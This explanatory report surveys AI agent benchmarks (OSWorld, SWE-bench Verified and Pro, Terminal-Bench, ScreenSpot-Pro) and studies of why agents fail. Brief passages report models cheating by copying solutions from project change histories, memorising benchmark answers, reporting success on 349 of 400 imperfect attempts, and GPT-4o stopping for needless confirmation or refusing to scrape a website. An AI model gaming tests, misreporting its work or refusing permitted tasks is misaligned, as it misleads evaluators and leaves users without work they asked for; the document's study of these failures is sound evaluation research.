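- **Unreliable starting states:** One setup program moved the cursor to the ninth line of a document. If the document was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place before the agent had done anything.

The group also adopted the cloud approach of *Windows Agent Arena* and offered to run other developers' agents itself. Eight tasks that depend on Google Drive still caused trouble, so Xie and colleagues let testers skip them, which is why some scores cover 361 tasks instead of 369.

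### OSWorld scores from 2025 to 2026

The group's own runs are the best basis for comparing models because their settings are consistent. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the group's records up to August 2026. All the models below worked without an accessibility tree or a separate tool for running code.

| Model | Date | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
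| OpenAI o3 | July 2025 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview (CUA) | July 2025 | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | – | – | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | – | – | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | – | – | 86.0% |

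Scores depend on the step budget. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when its budget rose from 15 to 100 steps, which is more than the gap between many models in the table. The small drops between 50 and 100 steps are probably due to chance, because most of these scores come from a single run, and a single-run score can vary by about five points by chance.

Scaffolds also raised scores. In the results published with OSWorld-Verified, o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5. The best system at that point, CoACT-1, which could write code as well as click, scored 60.76%.

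The first verified score above the human baseline came in December 2025, when Agent S3, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, reached 72.6% with ten attempts per task. Another scaffold, HIPPO Agent, scored 74.5% in February 2026 without multiple attempts. Models without a scaffold or code tool passed the baseline in April, when Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and Holo3, a model specialised in computer use, scored 80.4%. The company Intelligence Indeed has the highest score in the records, 90.2%, with an agent that can also run code.

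Fable 5's 86.0% is best compared with the 5.80% that the strongest screenshot-only agent scored in 2024. Most of that rise must reflect better agents, since repairs to the test could not plausibly account for 80 points. But the 2024 agents were allowed only 15 steps and were tested before the repairs.

### What an OSWorld score measures

Epoch AI reviewed every task when the best scores were almost 70% and found that most were simple by human standards. The median task needed six actions, and only about 12% needed more than 20. A high score therefore shows that an agent can do short, realistic jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document, but not that it can work independently for an afternoon.

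It also doesn't show that the agent is good with a mouse. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of tasks, such as closing a frozen program, need only a terminal, the window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or short Python scripts. Even models without a separate code tool can do this by opening a terminal on the virtual machine. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet software for Python this way. Scripting is a useful skill in an office assistant, but a different test is needed to show how the agent would handle a program that can't be scripted.

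Many instructions are also ambiguous. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box is part of a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. An agent that knows how to use the program can still fail by guessing the wrong meaning.

About 10% of tasks had serious errors. In one, the agent has to calculate a median price, but the stored answer is wrong. In another, the user wants to zoom out "a little bit" from an enormous spreadsheet, and the checker accepts any lower zoom level, even one that makes the cells unreadable. The errors can raise scores as well as lower them. If 10% of tasks were still flawed in August 2026, that would be about 36 tasks, while Fable 5 failed about 50. Flawed tasks could explain many of its failures, and small differences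 between the leading agents may not mean much.

The test also keeps changing. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, including one to find a cheap hotel room in New York for the following weekend. That task's checker looks for items at exact positions in the page's code, so a site redesign could make the task impossible. XLANG Lab had tried to repair checkers rather than rewrite tasks, but Epoch AI found that most instructions had changed in the July 2025 release and another 10% had changed since. Early and recent scores therefore come from somewhat different tests.

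The human baseline of 72.36% has the same problem because it comes from the original 2024 tasks. Some people probably failed because of errors that the OSWorld team later fixed, so a similar group might do better on the current version. The participants were also new to the software. They completed 85% of the tasks that take under a minute but only 50% of those that take over three minutes, where having to learn an unfamiliar program probably hurt them most.

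## What did software engineering tests show?

Desktop agents often did better when they could type commands instead of clicking. In software engineering tests, the agent works entirely by typing to fix a reported fault in a project's code. SWE-bench, the best-known of these benchmarks, appeared in October 2023, when the best model solved under 2% of its tasks. By June 2026, the top score on a cleaned-up version was 95.5%, but OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores on that version because it no longer trusted the results.

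### How a bug report becomes a task

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report faults or request features in posts called issues. A programmer who wants to resolve an issue submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, often with new tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned this record into tasks automatically:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects.
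2. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files.
3. They ran the new tests on the old code and again with the programmer's fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

This left 2,294 tasks, about one in forty. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It has to produce a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add.

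The checker applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests show whether the patch solves the problem. The pass-to-pass tests, which already passed on the old code, show whether the patch breaks anything else. The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reports that the function kernS, which reads formulas from text, crashes on "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The fail-to-pass test gives kernS the same formula and checks that the result equals 2x/(x − 1). An agent could pass by giving the variable a starting value or by rewriting the function without it, as long as SymPy's other tests still pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as a good task because the test checks exactly what the issue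 describes.

### Why the first models failed

The first models tested on SWE-bench received the issue and some of the code, and wrote a patch in one go without running anything, so they weren't agents. The average project had 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, far too much to fit in the input of any model of the time. Jimenez and colleagues therefore used a standard search program, BM25, to pick files that shared words with the issue. They also tried giving the models the right files.

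| What Claude 2 received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Files picked by the search program | 1.96% |
| The files that the programmer's fix changed | 4.8% |
| Only the code close to the programmer's changes | 5.9% |

Claude 2 did best. GPT-4 solved 1.3% of tasks with the search program, and ChatGPT-3.5 solved 0.17%.

With a limit of 27,000 tokens, the search program found none of the right files in almost half of the tasks. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the right files found from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The models had trouble picking out the relevant lines among so many others.

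Claude 2 still failed 94% of the time when it saw little except the code that needed changing, so finding the code was only part of the problem. When it worked from the search program's files, only 43% of its patches were well-formed enough to apply. Other patches made the wrong change. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, a model edited the right function but made it behave as if an optional setting were always on, so the patch failed a test that turned the setting off.

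### SWE-agent's commands

The next step was to let the model explore the code and run it. *Agentic AI Software Engineers* (2025) traces the wave of software agents to Cognition Labs' announcement of Devin. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes Devin as an agent that plans the work and then uses a file editor, a terminal and web search.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) studied how the design of such tools affects the agent. An agent with a plain Linux command line, or shell, can in principle do everything it needs to, but it may waste steps opening one folder after another or run a search that returns pages of irrelevant matches. To change a few lines in the middle of a file, it has to rewrite the whole file or use an awkward editing command, and neither shows it the result.

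SWE-agent keeps the shell and adds simpler commands:

- For searching, find_file looks for a file by name, while search_dir and search_file look for text. If there are more than 50 matches, the scaffold shows none of them and suggests a more specific search.
- For reading, open shows 100 numbered lines of a file. The agent can scroll or jump to a particular line with goto.
- For editing, a command such as edit 404:407 replaces those four lines and shows the new version. The scaffold first checks the code for obvious errors, such as a missing bracket. If it finds one, it cancels the edit, shows the error and asks the agent to try again.

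The scaffold also shortens every output except the last five to a single line, so that old text doesn't fill the model's input.

One successful run fixed a fault in Requests, a Python library for contacting websites. Under some conditions, the library sent the text "b'GET'" instead of the command "GET", and the website replied that the page didn't exist. The agent did the following:

1. It found and opened the file sessions.py, then searched for the function that did the faulty conversion. The search led to line 428.
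2. It edited the code to decode the command before converting it.
3. It wrote and ran a short script that sent a request of the kind described in the issue. This time the website replied normally.
4. It deleted the script and submitted its changes.

The programmer's fix had used a conversion function that already existed elsewhere in the library. The agent's patch was different but passed the tests.

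### How much the commands helped

Yang and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 more self-contained bug fixes.

| System, using GPT-4 Turbo | Solved on Lite | Average cost of a solved task |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, with files from the search program | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Agent with a plain shell | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

Slightly more than half of the improvement came from letting the model act, and the rest from the better commands. Yang and colleagues also cite a larger gain of 10.7 points over the shell, but the shell agent in that comparison had no worked example in its prompt. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of tasks.

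They then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Version of SWE-agent | Solved on Lite |
|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Search results one at a time | 12.0% |
| Whole file in view | 12.7% |
| Only 30 lines in view | 14.3% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| All earlier outputs in full | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |

Showing the agent search results one at a time, as editors made for people normally do, worked worse than giving it no special search commands. The agent tended to go through every match and use up its budget, whereas a person stops when a match looks right.

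Six runs of the standard version all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The loss from removing the worked example is less certain, because it amounts to only five tasks. Results on individual tasks varied a lot between runs, and SWE-agent solved 32.7% of tasks at least once over the six runs.

### Why SWE-agent failed

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 failed runs into categories. In 52.0%, the agent wrote a fix that was wrong or too narrow. In another 23.4%, it kept making invalid edits and never recovered. All other causes together, including failure to find the right file or the right place in it, made up less than a quarter. These shares are approximate, since the researchers checked GPT-4o's labels on only 15 runs and agreed with 13.

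With better search tools, the main difficulty had moved from finding the code to fixing it. Errors also tended to lead to more errors. Agents that started an edit eventually made a valid one 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed attempt. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a bigger budget would help much.

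### Agentless, a fixed procedure

Xia and colleagues questioned whether the model needed to choose its own actions at all. Their system, Agentless, takes every issue through the same stages:

1. The model reads a list of the project's files and names the suspicious ones. A search program adds files whose content resembles the issue.
2. The model sees an outline of those files, picks the relevant functions, and then reads their code to choose where to edit. It makes this last choice four times.
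3. For each of the four choices, it writes ten patches, making 40 in total.
4. It writes tests that try to reproduce the fault. Agentless runs them on the old code and keeps one that shows the fault.
5. Agentless keeps the patches that break the fewest existing tests. From these, it removes any that fail the new test, unless that would remove them all. It then submits the patch that appears most often.

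With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of Lite tasks at an average cost of $0.70. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. The best open-source agent in the comparison, AutoCodeRover-v2, solved 30.7%.

The best commercial system did better than Agentless, reaching 43.0%. The commercial agents also did better on issues that gave no clue about where the fault was. An agent that can follow up on what it finds has an advantage on such issues.

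Agentless also benefited from choosing among 40 patches, which has little to do with its fixed procedure. It solved 25.7% of tasks when it simply submitted the most common patch. Using the project's existing tests raised this to 27.0%, and adding the model's own tests raised it to 32.0%. A perfect choice among the 40 patches would have solved 42.0%. SWE-agent submitted only one patch per task, so the comparison can't show how much of Agentless's lead came from its fixed stages.

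The tests the model wrote were poor but still useful. Agentless wrote a test that reproduced the fault for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed with the programmer's real fix.

### Screening the tasks by hand

Xia and colleagues also read all 300 Lite tasks and found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact fix. Another 10.0% lacked information the agent needed, such as the required name of a new function.

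OpenAI worried about bad tasks for a different reason. It used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, as part of its policy on dangerous capabilities. Any impossible tasks would make the models look less capable than they were.

In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn asks why an option called "copy" has no effect. To pass, the agent has to make the library warn that the option is obsolete, using the exact wording of the real fix. The developers chose that wording in a discussion the agent can't see.

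OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one. They flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In total, OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the tasks. This probably overstates the problem, since a serious objection from one reviewer was enough to remove a task. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining tasks in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

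GPT-4o with Agentless solved 16% of tasks on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified's tasks were easier overall, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, especially the easier ones. This would be expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

Most of the remaining tasks are small. The reviewers estimated that an engineer familiar with the project could do 196 of the 500 in under 15 minutes, and that only 45 would take more than an hour. METR later tried to measure agents on much longer work with its time horizons.

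### Scores on SWE-bench Verified

The table below combines results from OpenAI, Xia and colleagues, and R&D World (2026), which collected scores from the developers' own reports.

| Date | System | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Agentless with GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 49.0% |
| About August 2025 | Best score at the time | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Best score at the time | 80.9% |
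| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |

The slow progress between August 2025 and February 2026 led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

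They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but any solution without a function of that name fails.

The tests in another 18.8% were too wide, meaning they checked for things the description left out. In a SymPy task, the original pull request fixed three faults and the tests cover all of them, but the agent sees a description of only one.

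### Leaked solutions

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers, because the projects are public and companies train their models on public code. Jimenez and colleagues had found little sign of this in 2023, when most models did about as well on tasks from that year as on older ones. But GPT-5.2 later solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a particular version of the software might have introduced this parameter.

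OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced one programmer's fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give details of its description and the exact code change. These examples prove that leaks occurred, but they don't show how much the leaks raised any model's score.

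On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI still runs models on 484 of the 500 tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Later scores make the audit's findings harder to interpret. The audit found flaws in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 84%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which means it failed only about 23 tasks and must have passed at least 59 or so of the flawed ones. It may have remembered the fixes, or it may have guessed well what a project's programmers would do. Guessing well is much more useful in real work, but the score doesn't show which it did.

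### SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench in 2026

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI built it to be harder than the original, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages, whereas Verified uses only Python.

The best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In June 2026, R&D World listed Mythos 5 at 80.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%.

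But the new benchmark had the same weakness as the old one, because its tasks also came from project histories. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review by engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unsound and stopped recommending it.

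Some broken tasks can raise scores because their tests check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That would limit a legitimate score to between 76% and 85%, so the best models may have little left to gain.

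The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' change histories.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, and its maintainers have repeatedly released harder versions. On version 2.1, R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% and Claude Fable 5 at 84.3%. Anthropic says that both use the same underlying model, but that Fable 5 passes some requests, such as those about cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. These handoffs probably explain at least part of the gap.

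*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led on version 3.0 with 43.5%. In OpenAI's comparison on version 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 55.8% and Fable 5 44.5%. That comparison contains no SWE-bench scores. Its other coding tests include FrontierCode, which Anthropic says also checks whether solutions meet the standards of high-quality production code. GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were nearly tied on the main part of that test, at just over 53%.

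### Why did code improve sooner than graphical control?

In 2024, SWE-agent scored 12.47% on SWE-bench, almost the same as the best score in the first OSWorld tests, 12.24%. By the summer of 2025, the best agents had reached 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified but only about 61% on OSWorld-Verified. In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 95.0% and 85.0% on the same two tests. Agents seem to have improved at coding sooner than at computer use, but the comparison is imprecise because the tasks differ in difficulty and both benchmarks had changed since 2024.

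One likely reason is that code is text, so a programming agent never has to work out where to click. Inaccurate clicks and poor results from screenshots in the first OSWorld tests showed how much this mattered on a desktop. Yang and colleagues also remarked in 2024 that models could not yet see well enough to operate complex graphical programs. There is therefore good evidence that difficulty reading screens held back early desktop agents, but the idea that it also explains the gap in 2025 is conjecture, because models had become much better at reading screens by then.

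Programming agents also get fast, specific feedback, and experiments have measured how much it helps them. Checking edits for errors raised SWE-agent's score from 15.0% to 18.0%, and using tests the model wrote raised Agentless's from 27.0% to 32.0%. But these experiments didn't give a desktop agent equally good feedback, so they can't show how much of the difference between coding and desktop agents is due to feedback.

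The third reason, plentiful training data, has the least direct evidence. Code is certainly easier to collect than the demonstrations for Mind2Web and CC-Net, which researchers had to pay people to record. Besides the 90,000 pull requests behind SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues gathered 19,000 pairs of issues and fixes from 37 other projects for training. Developers can also use a project's tests to reward an agent automatically during training. SWE-Gym and SWE-RL later used software projects to train agents.

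More data doesn't guarantee a better agent, though. Jimenez and colleagues trained an open model, SWE-Llama, on about 10,000 of their pairs, and it solved only 0.70% of SWE-bench tasks. To measure how much training data matters, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different amounts of code and screen data. Public code also contains the answers to many of the benchmark's tasks, so some of the apparent lead over graphical control may come from memorized answers.

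## Why did agents fail?

Most benchmarks record that an agent failed but not why. The agent may have clicked the wrong button, misunderstood the request or stopped too soon. A faulty checker may also have marked a correct result as a failure.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In the 122 attempts where the agent really had failed, a misplaced click was rarely the cause. More often, the agent had a bad plan or kept repeating an action that did nothing.

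### Failures that weren't the agent's fault

GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 attempts after reviewing the actions, written reasoning and screenshots. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Agent failed | Checker was wrong | Task was broken | Unclear |
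|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In one WebArena task, the agent had to identify which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It listed all five correctly, but the checker still marked its answer wrong. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from another. An OSWorld task about the battery level was impossible because the virtual machine had no battery information.

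With only 150 attempts, the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%, and the figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. The raters also differed on the 104 attempts that everyone labelled. Claude judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups judged 20.2% wrong. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit doesn't show how many recorded successes were mistaken or whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

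The share of wrong verdicts probably rises as agents improve, because genuine failures become rarer while the broken tasks remain.

### Planning, execution and verification

For each of the 122 genuine failures, Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that made the attempt fail.

| Stage | What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (43) | Kept planning without finding a workable alternative | 20 |
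| | Broke a requirement of the task | 18 |
| | Relied on a feature that didn't exist | 5 |
| Execution (17) | Chose the wrong control or screen position | 9 |
| | Gave an invalid command or needed an unavailable action | 6 |
| | Lost information from an earlier step | 2 |
| Verification (48) | Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 |
| | Stopped too early | 8 |
| | Checked the result wrongly or not at all | 4 |
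| Other | None of the above | 6 |
| Ambiguous | Could belong to more than one stage | 8 |

Verification errors make up 39% of the failures, planning errors 35%, and execution errors 14%. The web attempts came from AgentRewardBench, a collection published in 2025. Much of this therefore describes agents that are now fairly old.

### Single skills and single stages

In *WebSuite*, Li and Waldo (2024) tried to explain agents' failures by testing one skill at a time on simple pages they built. They ran two agents, SeeAct and the text-only natbot from 2022, and repeated every test eight times.

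| Skill | natbot | SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Type text | 100% | 96% |
| Select options | 100% | 70% |
| Click an element | 74% | 72% |
| Find information on a page | 53% | 34% |
| Filter or sort a table | 50% | 50% |
| Fill in a form | 19% | 44% |

Neither agent could drag the mouse, so they couldn't move sliders. Without the sliders, the clicking scores would be above 80%. Both agents succeeded every time at sorting a table but never at filtering one. When asked to show orders from the USA, natbot filtered the names for "USA" instead of the countries.

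Finding, filtering and filling in forms are harder partly because they combine several simpler actions. SeeAct could never operate a drop-down box, which helps explain why it never completed the more complex form. But natbot had all the separate skills it needed, typing and selecting perfectly, and still completed that form only once in eight attempts because it couldn't combine them reliably.

WebSuite could not measure how often agents got stuck. In early trials, agents often clicked the same element dozens of times, so Li and Waldo added time limits and automatic stopping rules. They wanted to test whether an agent could do the task at all, not whether it would stop at the right time. These limits and rules removed much of the behaviour that Dong and colleagues later found to be the most common cause of failure in their audit.

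Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, sorted failures by stage in a different setting, where agents wrote and ran code instead of operating a screen. They gave 34 tasks in web scraping, data analysis and file handling to three agent systems, each with GPT-4o and with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. The researchers read the logs and found 19 causes, which they grouped into planning, execution and response. They describe a typical case for each stage:

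- **Planning:** A user asked whether some data had a linear relationship. The agent stopped to ask for permission to use a linear analysis, although the task had already specified one.
- **Execution:** An agent had to count the functions on a documentation page. It counted every use of one HTML tag, but such pages also use that tag for other things, such as menus.
- **Response:** A column name contained an extra space, so the agent's lookup failed with an error. The agent then tried to fetch the whole row and got an empty table. It never found the cause and ran out of attempts.

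In the last case, the agent got an error message but couldn't understand it. GPT-4o, the stronger model, succeeded less often than GPT-4o mini in all three systems, completing 38% to 50% of tasks compared with 50% to 59%. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o had often made a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask for needless confirmation or because it refused to scrape a website.

### Clicking the wrong target

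An agent that reads the page's code can pick the wrong element even when it plans the right action. In WebSuite's online shop, SeeAct failed all 13 times it tried to open a search result, because it clicked the box around the link instead of the link.

An agent that works from screenshots also has to find the right point on the screen. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill separately from planning. People with at least five years' experience of programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD captured screens during their normal work, marked a target and wrote an instruction for it. The benchmark has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. The model gets one instruction and its screenshot, and it passes if the point it chooses falls inside the target.

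The targets are tiny, covering an average of 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in the earlier ScreenSpot benchmark. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, those areas equal squares 38 and 204 pixels wide, respectively.

The best model at launch, OS-Atlas-7B, found 18.9% of the targets. Its score rose to 48.1%, with no further training, when GPT-4o directed the search:

1. GPT-4o reads the instruction and suggests parts of the screen where the target is likely to be. It can use its general knowledge of software, such as the fact that a "new" button is often near a "delete" button.
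2. The system ranks these areas and crops the image to the most promising one.
3. Once the crop is small enough, OS-Atlas-7B looks for the target in it.
4. GPT-4o checks the result. If it's wrong, the search continues elsewhere.

OS-Atlas-7B could therefore recognise many controls that it missed on the full screen, where they were too small or surrounded by too much other content. Later models did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%, and GPT-6 Astra later passed 90%, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6，“强拆”App的墙*, a Chinese news report from September 2026.

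*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that some models still misclick often in real tasks. It tested agents on 305 long Linux tasks, each divided into subgoals, about nine on average, that the agent had to complete in order. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge decided whether each step made progress towards a subgoal, and the table gives the share of steps that did.

| Model | Clicking | Dragging or moving | Keyboard |
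|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

MiniMax M3, an open model, sometimes tried to close a window and missed the button in its corner. The stronger models rarely made such errors, though dragging was harder for them than clicking.

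These figures are only a rough guide to how accurately agents clicked, because an accurate click on the wrong menu doesn't make progress either. The judge was also much worse at recognising progress than at recognising a completed subgoal. When Wang and colleagues compared its judgements with human labels, it scored 74.7 out of 100 on progress, while people scored 94.1.

### Misreading the screen

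An agent can also press the right buttons but enter the wrong value. Artificial Analysis tested this in December 2026 with 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The models worked from screenshots alone, and a program checked each item in the saved files and gave partial credit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. Artificial Analysis examined why seven models lost points and found that five lost none to clicking, typing or saving. Misreading the screen caused 48% to 100% of the lost points, depending on the model.

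The best models' remaining errors were concentrated in two tasks that require following a drawn line. Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50 tasks, and more than 90% of the points GPT-6 Astra lost were on these two. These errors therefore don't show that the models generally have trouble reading spreadsheets.

The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher when they had code tools instead of a browser. That fits with misreading being the main problem, since a program can take values directly from the file.

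### Losing earlier information

Dong and colleagues traced only two failures to the agent losing information from an earlier step. This probably understates the problem for longer tasks, because most of the tasks they sampled were short. On the much longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, losing track of intermediate information is a recognised cause of failure.

The amount of text matters as well as the number of steps. In Lu and colleagues' web tasks, one oversized HTML file could fill the model's context window and push out earlier parts of the conversation. The agent's next response then had little to do with what it had been doing.

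### Repeating actions that change nothing

In one WorkArena attempt from the audit, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". GPT-4 got stuck in a similar way on WebArena in 2023.

Dong and colleagues counted repetition as a verification failure if the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had no effect. If the agent noticed but didn't come up with another action, they counted it as a planning failure. The first kind should be easy to detect, since a program can look for repeated actions that don't change the screen. They propose such a check but haven't tested it, and they warn that a slow page would set off false alarms.

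An agent that detects it is stuck still has to decide when to stop trying. Wang and colleagues measured how many steps models spent on subgoals they failed to complete.

| Model | Steps on an achievable subgoal it failed | Steps on an impossible subgoal | Achievable subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.2 | 17.8 | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.7 | 39.8 | 89.2% |
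| MiniMax M3 | 64.3 | 80.7 | 52.5% |

Claude Opus 5 gave up quickly on impossible subgoals, which saves time and money. But it gave up almost as quickly on achievable ones, and it completed fewer of them than Sonnet 5, which was far more persistent. Persistence wasn't necessary for a high score, though. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up soonest on the achievable subgoals it failed, but still completed more than either of the other two models.

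In one attempt, even Opus 5 took 59 steps in a row that had nothing to do with the task.

### Stopping early and reporting false success

Some agents stop with obvious work left. Li and Waldo describe one that left a form after filling in a single field. Other agents complete every planned step but never check that the last one worked. *Web Bench*, a browser benchmark from Skyvern, which sells a web agent, describes agents that pressed "Submit" and assumed they had finished, when a CAPTCHA had appeared that they still had to solve.

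In the audit, these two causes accounted for 12 of the 122 failures. False reports of success are much more common than that, because an agent that failed for another reason may also report success. In the office test, agents reported 349 of 400 imperfect attempts as done.

Many of these reports were probably unintentional errors. The prompt told the model to finish once it believed the work was complete, and a model that has misread a number has nothing to indicate that the result is wrong. Checking again may not help much, since for four of the models, between 29% and 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt.

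### How the mix has changed

In the first OSWorld tests in 2024, more than 75% of the failed attempts that Xie and colleagues examined included inaccurate clicks. In Dong and colleagues' 2026 audit, choosing the wrong control or position was the main cause of only 7% of the genuine failures. Part of the difference arises because Xie and colleagues counted every failed attempt with a bad click, while Dong and colleagues counted only those in which the bad click was the first decisive mistake.

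Still, the scores on ScreenSpot-Pro and the office test leave little doubt that the best models now click accurately. Their remaining failures are mostly misreading, poor plans and missing checks. Software agents followed a similar pattern. Once SWE-agent had good search tools, about half of its failures were fixes that were wrong or too narrow. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes the same trend on projects made up of emails, messages and data files, where weaker models fail at basic execution and the errors shift as models improve.

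Not all weaker models have reached this point, and an easy benchmark can hide that. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld but completed every achievable subgoal in only 28.9% of OSWorld-Pro tasks. Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 83.4% to 75.7%, and Opus 4.8 had the highest OSWorld-Pro score, 77.7%. The gap between MiniMax M3 and Opus 5 was widest on unfamiliar versions of Linux and its desktop, where MiniMax M3 completed 10.1% of tasks and Opus 5 completed 74.7%.

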